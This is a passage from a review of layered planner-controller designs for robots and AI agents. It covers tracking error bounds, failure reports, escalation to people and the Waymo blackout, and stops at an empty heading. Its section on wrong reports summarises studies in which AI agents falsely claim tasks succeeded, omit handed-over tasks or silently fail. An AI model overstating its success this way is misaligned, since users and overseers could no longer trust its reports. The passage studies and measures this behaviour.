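| FastSlow-LMDrive, slowed down | 10 Hz | 82.1 | 0.45 | 34.0 |
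| FastSlow-LMDrive | 20 Hz | 94.0 | 0.37 | 32.9 |

Completion rose by 57 points in all, 45 from the new controller and 12 from the higher update rate. More frequent updates also reduced wrong turns and other departures from the route (from 11.3 to 4.3 per kilometre) and red-light violations (from 10.4 to 6.9). The overall driving score did not improve, because the car committed more infractions in total. The slowed-down version had only one run and the other two versions had two each, so the small difference between 34.0 and 32.9 is not meaningful.

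These results concern the controller's update rate more than the planner's. The large model updated its cache at 5 Hz, which is fast for a planner, and the cache was never more than 150 ms behind the current frame. The sidewalk robot used advice at least ten times older. The simulator also waited for each command. A full step, including processing sensor data, took 58 ms, so in real time the car would have received about 17 commands a second, not 20.

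The new system also hit other vehicles more often than LMDrive did (11.2 times per kilometre, against 3.2), though it hit fixed objects less often (2.2 against 10.3). This is partly because LMDrive often got lost before it reached busy traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be the whole explanation, since the figures already allow for distance, and conclude that the controller had not learned to deal safely with that traffic. The software that turns the controller's planned path into steering and braking was also still tuned for 10 Hz.

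## When can a planner rely on its commands being carried out?

Even an up-to-date command from the planner can describe a movement that the body can't make exactly. The planner may treat a drone as a point that changes direction instantly, but the real drone has to tilt first and drifts in the wind. Control engineers deal with this by designing the controller to have a guaranteed maximum tracking error and making the planner keep at least that distance from every obstacle and limit.

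### The error bound and the margin

The agreement has four parts:

1. The planner uses a simplified model, $\dot z = \hat f(z, v)$, in which $z$ might be just a position and $v$ a velocity. A detailed model, $\dot x = f(x, u, d)$, describes the robot itself. Here $x$ also includes things like tilt and speed, $u$ is the motor command, and $d$ is a disturbance such as wind.
2. Running the simplified model produces a reference path $z(t)$.
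3. Engineers prove an error bound $\varepsilon$. For every path the planner may produce, and every disturbance up to a stated strength, the robot's position $p(t)$ satisfies $\lVert p(t) - z(t) \rVert \le \varepsilon$.
4. The planner works with tightened constraints. It may use a point only if everything within $\varepsilon$ of that point is safe.

Suppose the household robot is round and 0.50 m across, and the hallway to the kitchen narrows to 0.80 m. The planned path has to stay $0.25 + \varepsilon$ from each wall, which leaves the planner a strip of width

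$$0.80 - 0.50 - 2\varepsilon$$

With a bound of 0.10 m, the strip is 0.10 m wide and the robot can use the hallway. With a bound of 0.20 m, the width is negative, so the planner has to find another route to the kitchen, even though the robot would fit through the hallway and might get through on most attempts.

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the bound by treating tracking as a pursuit game. The controller steers the robot toward the planner's moving point, while the planner's moves and the wind are assumed to be the worst possible for the controller. The bound is the largest distance between the robot and the point when both sides play optimally. A real planner doesn't choose its moves to increase that distance, so the actual error is usually smaller. The calculation depends only on where the robot is relative to the point, so engineers can do it once, in advance,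 for all routes.

For a simulated quadcopter with planned speeds of up to 0.5 m/s and wind of up to 0.1 m/s along each axis, the bound was 0.81 m in each direction. The planner could therefore only use gaps more than 1.62 m wide, before allowing for the size of the drone. Any controller may fly the drone while it is well inside the bound, but a precomputed safety controller has to take over at the edge.

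Planning slower motion reduces the margin. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) lowers the planner's speed limit near obstacles and raises it again in the open. Changing the margin mid-flight is difficult because the planner sometimes has to restart its path and can't always do so from the robot's current position, which may lie inside an enlarged obstacle.

The controller can also give the margin priority over the path. In *STL-GCS* (2026), the planner produces a reference trajectory and a series of permitted regions that change over time. The controller follows the trajectory where it can, but keeping the robot inside the regions takes priority.

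### Three layers from one problem

Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, derive this kind of agreement from the single large problem of finding motor commands that achieve the goal, obey the robot's physics and always stay within safety limits. Because that problem is usually too hard to solve in one piece, they describe the robot's movement in three ways, as a sequence of grid cells $s$, a reference trajectory $r$ and the actual motion $x$, and require all three to agree.

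They then drop most of that requirement, which splits the problem into three easier ones. A decision layer chooses the cells, a trajectory planner finds a path through them, and a feedback controller makes the robot follow the path. Because $r$ and $x$ can now differ, the planner has to tighten its constraints to allow for the tracking error. In their example, a wheeled robot has to stay inside a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. If the controller keeps the error below 0.05, the planned path has to stay between −0.95 and 0.95.

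The planner and the controller run at different rates:

$$\text{slow:}\quad y(k+1) = A\,y(k) + B\,v(k)$$
$$\text{fast:}\quad \dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,\bigl(u + u_{\text{plan}}(k)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the simplified state, $v$ is the planner's input and $k$ counts planner steps. The planner's contribution to the motor command, $u_{\text{plan}}$, stays constant until the next planner step, while the controller adjusts $u$ continuously. At every planner step, $y$ starts again from the robot's measured state, so errors in one plan don't carry over into the next.

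A safety theorem in the same paper gives a condition for the controller being fast enough. Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle. The planner chooses velocities that satisfy $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, so the robot has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. The controller makes the velocity error $e$ shrink at least as fast as $M e^{-\lambda t}$. If $\lambda > \alpha$, the robot never hits the obstacle, provided that it starts at a distance of at least

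$$\frac{M}{\lambda - \alpha}\,\lVert e(0) \rVert$$

With $M = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ per second and an initial velocity error of 0.5 m/s, a controller with $\lambda = 6$ per second needs 0.10 m of room, while one with $\lambda = 1.5$ per second needs 1 m. The required distance grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches $\alpha$.

Matni and colleagues leave disturbances and modelling errors out of the framework, and say that how to include them systematically is an open problem. They also note that the usual "best-effort" tracking controllers have no error guarantee. They report one practical test of safety constraints in more than one layer, in which a four-legged robot had to walk on stepping stones. With a safety constraint in both the planner and the controller, the robot missed no stones in 140 steps. It missed five with the constraint only in the controller, and six with the constraint only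 in the planner.

### A theorem for linear systems

Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, prove a guarantee with a bound that engineers can compute. It rests on these assumptions:

- Linear equations describe both the simplified model and the robot.
- The controller can measure the robot's full state, and there are no disturbances.
- The plan and the robot start at the same position (or other output), and each planner step lasts a whole number of controller steps.
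- A controller can stabilise the robot, and the robot can follow the simplified model exactly whenever the planner's input is zero.

The controller computes

$$u = R\bar u + Q\bar x + K(x - P\bar x)$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar x$ are the input and state of the simplified model, and $P$ translates that state into the robot's own variables. The first two terms drive the robot along the plan, and the last corrects deviations from it. The error bound is

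$$\varepsilon = \max\{\text{initial mismatch},\ \gamma\,\bar u_{\max}\}$$

where $\bar u_{\max}$ is the strongest input the planner may use and $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on the two models and the controller. If the initial mismatch is zero, a planner restricted to inputs half as strong needs only half the margin.

The guarantees don't all hold at the same moments:

| Guarantee | At planner steps | At the controller steps in between |
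|---|---|---|
| Robot within $\varepsilon$ of the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Output limits, such as walls | Yes | No |
| Input limits, such as motor strength | Yes | Only if $Q = 0$ |

The planner can miss collisions with walls because it checks its path only at its own steps. A path can be safe at 0 s and at 1 s but cut across a corner in between, and a robot that follows it will hit the corner. Setting $Q = 0$ helps with input limits because the planner's share of the motor command then stays constant between planner steps, so one check covers the whole interval.

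Checking the constraints at every controller step still leaves the time between steps unchecked. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) tightens the constraints further, so that satisfying them at each step also guarantees safety between steps. For example, a robot that moves at no more than 1 m/s and checks its position every 0.1 s is never more than 5 cm from a checked position, so an extra margin of 5 cm is enough.

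Stamouli and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot in a maze whose narrowest corridor was 0.75 units wide. The planner chose an acceleration once a second, but the robot could change its acceleration only gradually. With the controller also running at 1 Hz, the error bound was 0.83 units, more than half the corridor's width, so no safe plan existed. At 2 Hz the bound fell to at most 0.23, which left the planner a strip at least 0.29 units wide in the narrowest corridor, and the robot stayed clear of the walls throughout. Running the controller even faster reduced the bound further, but the way they computed the controller then restricted the planner to weaker inputs.

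### Why the lower loop has to settle first

Suppose a drone hovers 1 m to the right of its target. At every step, an outer loop measures the drone's position and commands a move that would cancel the error. If the inner loops finish the move before the next measurement, the drone reaches the target in one step.

Now suppose that every move takes effect two steps late. The outer loop measures the same 1 m error three times and commands the same move three times. The drone's position at successive steps, in metres to the right of the target, is

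$$1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 0,\ -1,\ -2,\ -2,\ -1,\ 1,\ 3,\ 4$$

The drone overshoots by 2 m to the left and then by 4 m to the right, and the swings keep growing, even though no individual command is wrong. If each command corrects only a quarter of the error, the drone overshoots by about 14 cm and then settles.

*Unlocking Stopped-Rotor Flight* (2025) found the same pattern in the yaw control of a new type of aircraft. The aircraft became more stable with gentler settings in the outer loop and less stable with gentler settings in the inner loop. *Design of a Trajectory Tracking Controller for a Nanoquadcopter* (2016) gives the usual rule of thumb that the inner loop should ideally settle before the outer loop changes its target. If a fault slows the inner loop, the outer loop has to slow down too, so the method in *Innovative Gain Reconfiguration for Active Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (2024) recalculates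 the outer loop's settings from the inner loop's during flight.

*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) makes the rule of thumb explicit by requiring the time between planner commands to be at least the lower loop's settling time. Suppose a new command moves the target by 1 m, the error shrinks as $e^{-5t}$, and the planner needs the robot within 5 cm of the target. Without disturbances, this takes $\ln(20)/5 \approx 0.6$ s, so the planner should send at most about 1.7 commands a second. The planner also has to limit how far the target jumps, because a larger jump takes longer to settle.

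Commands go stale, which is a reason to update them often, but the planner has to leave the controller enough time to settle between updates. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In a simulated energy store with a battery and a supercapacitor, it was stricter than it needed to be because the controller could compensate for the known load in advance.

Takayama and colleagues also place a "reference governor" between the layers. It moves the controller's target gradually towards the planner's, slowing as the safety margin shrinks and stopping when none is left. If the planner can't find a feasible plan, the system repeats the last command. It stays safe because safety depends only on the lower layer, but it may make no progress, since reaching the goal requires both layers.

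A faster controller also has a drawback. For the quadcopter controller in *$\mathcal{L}_1$Quad* (2023), a higher bandwidth gives a smaller error bound but can make the drone less robust. Any error left in the inner loop also uses up part of the stability margin. In *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2026), this error adds to the errors caused by the drones' influence on one another and by planning only a short way ahead.

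### Learned controllers and language models

A neural network can have a tracking guarantee too. Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, train a controller together with a function $V(e)$ that measures the size of the tracking error. They require that

$$V(e) \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \dot V(e) < 0$$

An error that reaches the edge of the region $V \le 1$ must shrink, so it can never leave the region. After each round of training, a solver searches for a combination of error, planner input and disturbance that breaks this rule. Any counterexamples go into the training data for the next round.

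If the solver finds no counterexamples, the bound holds within the range it searched, up to numerical precision. If the solver is still finding them after the last round, the algorithm returns the latest controller anyway, so engineers have to check how training ended. Li, Kurtz and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on two car models and the quadcopter model from *FaSTrack*.

This is hard to extend to a VLA. The solver needs equations for how the error changes, and the controllers in these tests received only a few numbers about the robot's motion and the plan. A VLA's movements depend on camera images, and no practical set of equations covers every kitchen, lighting condition and pile of dishes. A more basic difficulty is that commands like "pick up the cup" contain no reference path, so there is no tracking error to bound. The robot might miss the cup, knock it over or pick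 up a different one.

If a language model chooses the destination and a conventional motion planner and controller take the robot there, the tracking bound still protects the robot from known, stationary obstacles, whichever destination the model chooses. *FaSTrack* works with any path planner, including a neural network, as long as the path respects the speed limit and avoids the enlarged obstacles. Ordinary software can check both conditions. The guarantee covers only collisions, so the robot may go to the wrong room if the model chooses the wrong destination.

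Where there is no proof, engineers can measure the errors. *Goal-Reaching Trajectory Design Near Danger with Piecewise Affine Reach-avoid Computation* (2024) estimates the tracking error from samples and assumes that the estimate is valid only within the sampled range. Even within that range, later errors can be larger than any in the sample. After 1,000 independent runs under the same conditions, the next run has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the largest error so far. A robot that makes 200 such movements a day would exceed that error about once every five days.

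For skills, the equivalent measurement is a success rate, but a small test can easily miss rare failures. On three of its tasks, the robot dog running TypeGo succeeded in all ten trials. With 95% confidence, this rules out only failure rates above about 26% for each task.

Proved bounds also need some measurement, because the proof is about a model. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) therefore uses two margins for a two-wheeled Segway robot, one for the difference between the planning model and a detailed model, and another for the difference between the detailed model and the actual robot.

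A runtime monitor compares the robot's position with the plan during the movement and intervenes if the error gets too large. It can respond to failures that nobody measured in advance, but it may respond too late. A robot moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s² travels another 0.35 m, so the monitor has to intervene at least that far from the wall. The monitor also needs a safe action to switch to, and a drone can't just switch off its motors. *FaSTrack* can wait until the drone reaches the edge of the bound before switching to its safety controller, because a calculation done in advance shows that this controller can always keep the drone inside. A monitor on a learned controller usually has no such proof.

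Boss and Waymo's cars check whether a planned trajectory is feasible before they follow it. For a language-model planner, software can check before the arm moves that a skill's preconditions are met and that the arm can reach the object. Such a check can still approve an impossible action if its information about the world is wrong or incomplete, for example when the cup to be lifted is stuck to the counter.

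## What should a controller report back, and who should handle an error?

If a cup is stuck to the counter, the robot detects this only when the controller tries to lift it. The planner can respond sensibly only if the controller reports what happened. The system's designer also has to decide which problems the controller should solve by itself.

### What a report can contain

Take the household robot at the closed kitchen door again. It turns the handle and pushes, but the door doesn't open. If the controller reports only "failed", the planner can't tell whether the door is locked, the wheels slipped or the time ran out. Slipping wheels call for another attempt, while a locked door calls for a key or another route. A more useful report might be:

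| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Failed |
| Reason | The kitchen door is closed. The handle turned, but the door did not move. |
| Progress | Reached the door after 14 s. Has not entered the kitchen. |
| State of the world | Robot in the hallway, 0.5 m from the door, hand empty. Camera image attached. |
| Already tried | Pushed twice with the handle turned. |
| Request | Another route, or a person to open the door. |

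The planner can now plan again from the hallway without a third push. The reason given includes only what the robot observed. Reporting that the door is locked would be a guess, since there might be a chair behind it.

*RobotUse* (2026) describes a robot system that uses similar reports. A main agent gives a subgoal to a subagent, which returns the outcome and the reason for it, a current image, the choices and revisions it made, and any unresolved issues. The detailed history stays with the subagent.

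A controller's reason for failing is most useful if it concerns something the planner can change. In the parking system of *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories* (2026), the planner is a language model that chooses a few intermediate positions for the car, and an optimiser works out the path between them. When the optimiser fails, a second language model turns its diagnostics into an explanation. In one case, the explanation was that the car's front overhang would swing into the corner of an obstacle as the car reversed. The planner doesn't choose steering angles, but it could move the intermediate position further into the open space. The new path passed the checks.

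### How much a better report helps

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) showed early on that reports help a language-model planner. A robot arm had to finish a stack of blocks and sort objects on a table. With one look at the table at the start and no reports afterwards, it succeeded in 20% of runs. A success flag after each action raised this to 40%, and an updated list of visible objects alone raised it to 45%. With both, the arm succeeded in 90% of runs. The planner could use the flag to tell when to retry a failed grasp, and the list to find objects that had been hidden at the start.

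They also tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where people sometimes interfered to make its skills fail. The gains there were smaller. Because the researchers deliberately caused extra failures in both settings, reports were more useful than they would be on a robot that rarely fails. In the kitchen, people supplied the object descriptions, so the results don't show how well the robot could have produced its own.

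*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of letting a language model retry a failed plan from the effect of explaining the failure. The language model writes plans for groups of machines such as trucks, drones and robot arms. A solver then looks for movements that follow the plan and obey the physical limits. If it finds none, the system either gives up, tells the language model only that an error occurred, or tells it which constraint failed and which tasks were involved.

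In one mission, two trucks must drive to their destinations at the same time and stay at least 1 m apart. Their direct routes cross, and at equal speeds the trucks reach the crossing together. A planner that receives only the message "an error" might change the time limit or the order of unloading, neither of which would help. On the missions with these trucks, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in none of its 20 runs with the bare message and in 95% with the detailed report.

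The table compares these results with those from the parking system, which allowed three attempts whether or not the planner received explanations.

| Test | No report or second plan | Success flag, or retry without reasons | More detailed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, tabletop | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Huang and colleagues, kitchen | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Dai and colleagues, GPT-5 | 54.3% | 63.6% | 87.9% |
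| Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.1% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus | 50.0% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| *From Semantic Decisions to Feasible Trajectories*, planning | not tested | 79.8% | 94.7% |

The explanation helped GPT-5 and Qwen more than the second attempt did, while DeepSeek gained more from the second attempt. In the parking tests, explanations also raised the simulated car's success rate from 68.4% to 84.2%. Detailed feedback seems to help during training too. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), a model trained with explanations of its errors solved 64% of a difficult set of block puzzles, compared with 49% for one trained with only "valid" or "invalid" as feedback.

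Failures are easier to explain in these conditions because the solver and the optimiser have a complete model of the scene and report before anything moves. A robot at a real door has to work out from its sensors why it failed.

A planner can also respond to an accurate report with a plan that fixes the error but no longer meets the user's request. After a report that the trucks would collide, the language model sometimes sent them one after the other. This plan was safe and the solver accepted it, but the user had asked for the trucks to drive in parallel. With GPT-5, the solver found feasible movements in 91.4% of runs, but only 87.9% met the original request. The planner therefore has to check each revised plan against the request as well as the error.

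*ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui et al., 2026) shows how such a loop works when both layers are language models. The planner sends one subtask at a time, such as putting a lemon in the trash. The executor, here the controller, calls functions to find, pick and place objects, then summarises the results for the planner in messages such as "Object orange not found". The planner then chooses the next subtask.

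The executor can either call one function at a time and read each result, or write a program for the whole subtask. Single calls let the executor correct a small mistake, such as a wrong object name, without involving the planner. With half marks for partly solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93.5% with single calls and 92.6% with programs, but single calls took 83 s per task, compared with 33 s for programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.9 points higher with single calls than with programs, while GPT-5 scored 5.5 points lower.

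Gaboardi dos Santos and colleagues did not test the system without reports, so these figures don't show how much the summaries help. The test software also counted every movement as successful if its parameters had the right format, so the executor never had to report a failed movement, such as dropping the lemon.

### When the report is wrong

A false report of success can do more harm than a bare "failed", because the planner moves on to the next step. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely report success in simulated customer service, where software can compare an agent's final message with the database. An agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

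Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Most tasks succeeded, so the share of success claims that were false was much lower. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of these claims across the two areas were false, which is still too many for a planner that must rely on ten reports in a row.

In telephone support, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in this setting could check the result independently, for example by seeing whether the phone worked. Advani thinks this check may explain the lower rate but notes that more settings like it are needed to establish this.

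Models that control robots also report success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs for a simulated two-armed robot and compared their claims with a hidden check of the objects. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the software around it. A robot arm can complete every commanded movement and still fail the task, for instance if the object slips out of the gripper, so an accurate report that the arm completed its movements can be misleading about the task.

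A coding agent may test only part of its work but report on all of it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in that study.

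Training may encourage false claims of completion. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that if graders reward work that looks complete, such a claim can score better than an honest report of partial work, but the paper did not test this explanation.

Controllers can also fail to report a success. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but did not report success in 201 of them. It usually kept moving around instead. A planner waiting for that report would lose time or order the same work again.

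### Checking the world

The usual remedy is a postcondition, a condition that must be true of the world if the command succeeded. For "pick up the cup", it should test that the cup is in the hand, not that the fingers have closed. The check also needs a source of information other than the one the report relies on. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a website that the researchers had altered to show a false success message. It declared the task finished without checking the order status, which would have revealed the problem.

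Asking another language model to read the record of a run is a weaker check. Advani tested five models as judges and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. Simple word-frequency classifiers reached 0.83 on tasks not used in training. On a second test, involving personal apps, classifiers based on the sequence of software calls reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. The judges were older models, so current ones may do better. Advani recommends using the classifiers to select runs for closer inspection, but they need labelled examples from the same kind of work.

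An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose 90 of 100 grasps succeed, and a camera check detects 8 of the 10 failures but also rejects 5% of the successes. On average, it accepts 85.5 successful grasps and 2 failed ones, so the share of accepted grasps that actually failed is 2.3%, compared with 10% without the check. If the robot retries every rejected grasp under the same conditions, the chance of completing ten grasps without an undetected failure rises from 35% to 79%.

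This adds 4 or 5 needless retries per 100 grasps. Huang and colleagues' success detectors made both kinds of error. Missed successes led to extra attempts, and missed failures gave the planner wrong information about the scene. Grasping a cup again is usually harmless, but pouring water or making a payment again is not. For those actions, the controller should check again whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying.

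### When the report leaves out what matters

A report can be true and still omit the detail the planner needs. In one run described in *QueenBee* (2026), a language-model agent had to pass on ten tasks from another agent and left out all ten. In another design, the agents had instructions to copy all data word for word, and a central agent sent them all the same complete list. All 100 tasks reached every agent in all three runs.

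Long chains make omissions more likely. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss over repeated handovers came from summarising earlier summaries. Writing each new summary from the original record removed that loss. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) found that rewording can also weaken a firm instruction to stop, so it is safer to copy such instructions exactly. Details can also be lost from commands sent down the chain. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), orchestrators based on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each left out a required field name in 4 of 18 projects, though Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did.

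A practical report combines a short summary, fixed fields for the outcome, the reason and any limits that still apply, and a link to the full record. The planner reads the summary first and opens the record if something doesn't fit.

### How far up a problem should go

Once the controller has detected a failure, there are several possible responses:

| Response | At the kitchen door | Who handles it |
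|---|---|---|
| Retry | Push again | Controller |
| Try another method | Pull instead of pushing | Controller |
| Replan | Enter through the dining room | Planner |
| Ask a person | "The kitchen door won't open. Can you help?" | Person |
| Stop safely | Wait at the side of the hallway | Controller |

The controller should usually handle any problem it can solve without changing the command. In *RobotUse*, the subagent hands back control when it has finished or when it can't continue without rethinking the subgoal or its constraints. Dai and colleagues' system makes a similar distinction. If the language model writes the details of a step in the wrong format, the model corrects only those details, but if the solver finds no feasible movement, the model revises the whole plan.

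Retrying makes sense only while another attempt might turn out differently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the door is locked, and that the robot's push fails 30% of the time even when it isn't. After one failed push, the probability that the door is locked is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 27\%$$

After two failures it is 55%, and after three it is 80%, so two or three attempts are reasonable, but ten are not. Language models don't always stop in time. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that they often repeated failed actions on websites despite feedback. In the robot tests of *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026), models had more trouble correcting failed attempts without a comparison of the requested and actual movements.

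Sometimes there isn't time for a higher level to decide what to do. If a person steps in front of the robot, the controller has to stop the wheels first and report afterwards. It has to be able to stop even when the higher levels don't respond. The safe way to stop depends on the machine. A household robot can wait in the hallway, but a car may have to leave the traffic lane before stopping.

Some problems should go to a person even if the robot could solve them. The robot might be strong enough to force the door, but its owner should decide whether getting the cup is worth breaking the lock. The same applies to spending money or deleting files. A person can make these decisions only if the agent reports the obstacle instead of working around it.

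People can also give bad answers. Senator Markey's office questioned seven driverless-car companies in 2026 and says all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The office adds that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. There may also be too few people to help when many machines need it at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections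 and added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they met the regulator's definition of a car that couldn't proceed without help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and one car could account for several. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself once it had an answer or the road had cleared.

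According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), remote assistants answer requests from the cars but do not drive them, and the car can accept or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough if cars rarely need help and do so at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need help with the same problem on the same evening.

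An invented example shows why the delays grow so quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 s per request on average, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. Requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies. Standard queueing formulas then give these average waits before an assistant picks up a request:

| Requests per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 s |
| 18 | 20 s |
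| 19 | 50 s |
| 24 | Keeps growing |

At 24 requests a minute, the backlog grows by about four a minute. After 10 minutes, 40 cars are waiting and a new request takes 2 minutes to reach an assistant. After 30 minutes, 120 cars are waiting and the delay is 6 minutes. Demand is only a third higher than at 18 requests a minute, but the delay has risen from 20 seconds to 6 minutes and is still growing. If demand then drops to 10 a minute, the backlog takes 12 minutes to clear.

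The real situation can be worse, because waiting cars create new problems. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free particular cars first. Smith also suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests may have made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have.

The effects went beyond Waymo's passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo's hotline for reporting stuck cars was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars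 still had to get off the streets.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. Koopman thinks Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment. The requests had worked in smaller outages, when fewer cars needed an answer at once.

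Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. In the invented example, cutting requests from 24 to 18 a minute would shorten the wait to 20 s without extra staff. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo also described a new system for prioritising problems and more training for hotline staff at a city hearing in March 2026. It would not say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

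The blackout marker deals with one shared cause, but the next could be an earthquake or a mobile network failure. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Extra staff would help in many kinds of emergency, but not if the cars can't reach them. Outsiders also can't easily judge how much spare capacity a company has. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often their remote assistants intervene.

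Cars also need something safe to do when no answer comes. At a dark signal, a car that has waited too long could turn off the road or pull over where there is room, instead of staying in the lane. Driving on after a timeout would defeat the purpose of asking, and some intersections are harder than a four-way stop. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

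## Does the split make an agent easier to inspect?

Suppose the household robot's planner writes "go to the kitchen, pick up the blue cup, put it on the sofa table". The robot's owner can read this plan in a few seconds, but the controller might still pick up a red cup. If no cup arrives, the owner may want to know whether the plan was bad or the grasp failed.

People who call layered agents easier to inspect may mean that the plan is readable, that the plan predicts what the agent does, or that engineers can trace a failure to one layer. These claims need separate evidence, because an agent could write clear plans and ignore them, or follow every plan exactly and leave no record of which layer caused a failure.

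### Plans for 104 web tasks

The March 2026 study *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* is relevant to both readability and tracing failures. It tested three small, inexpensive models on 104 live-website tasks, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The models were GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model first wrote a list of subgoals, then tried to complete them by clicking and typing, while a judge model checked whether each subgoal's postcondition was met. If a subgoal kept failing, the planner could revise the plan once.

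The planner wrote its subgoals either in plain language or as PDDL actions. For finding the cheapest red T-shirt, a PDDL plan might be `(search "red t-shirt")`, `(filter_by_price "low")`, `(select_top_result)`. The language model wrote these lines itself, without a solver. The researchers compared the results with human plans, which they had built from experts' notes on the steps each task requires. These are the figures for GPT-5 nano:

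| | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Model's steps that match a human step | 70.6% | 84.6% |
| Human steps with one exact counterpart | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps that the model split into several | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing from the model's plan | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Subgoals per plan (human plans: 3.0) | 5.5 | 4.4 |

The model seldom left out a step, but it added many unnecessary ones that weren't in the human plan. PDDL reduced the number of extra steps. Its advantage was smaller for the other two models. For Haiku, 89.9% of steps matched with PDDL and 83.6% without it. For Gemini, the figures were 81.7% and 78.4%.

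Agreement with a human plan is only an indirect sign of readability. A more direct test would be to ask people to read the plans and find the mistakes, which the study did not do. Someone who has never programmed might also prefer five sentences to four lines of PDDL.

### Which layer failed?

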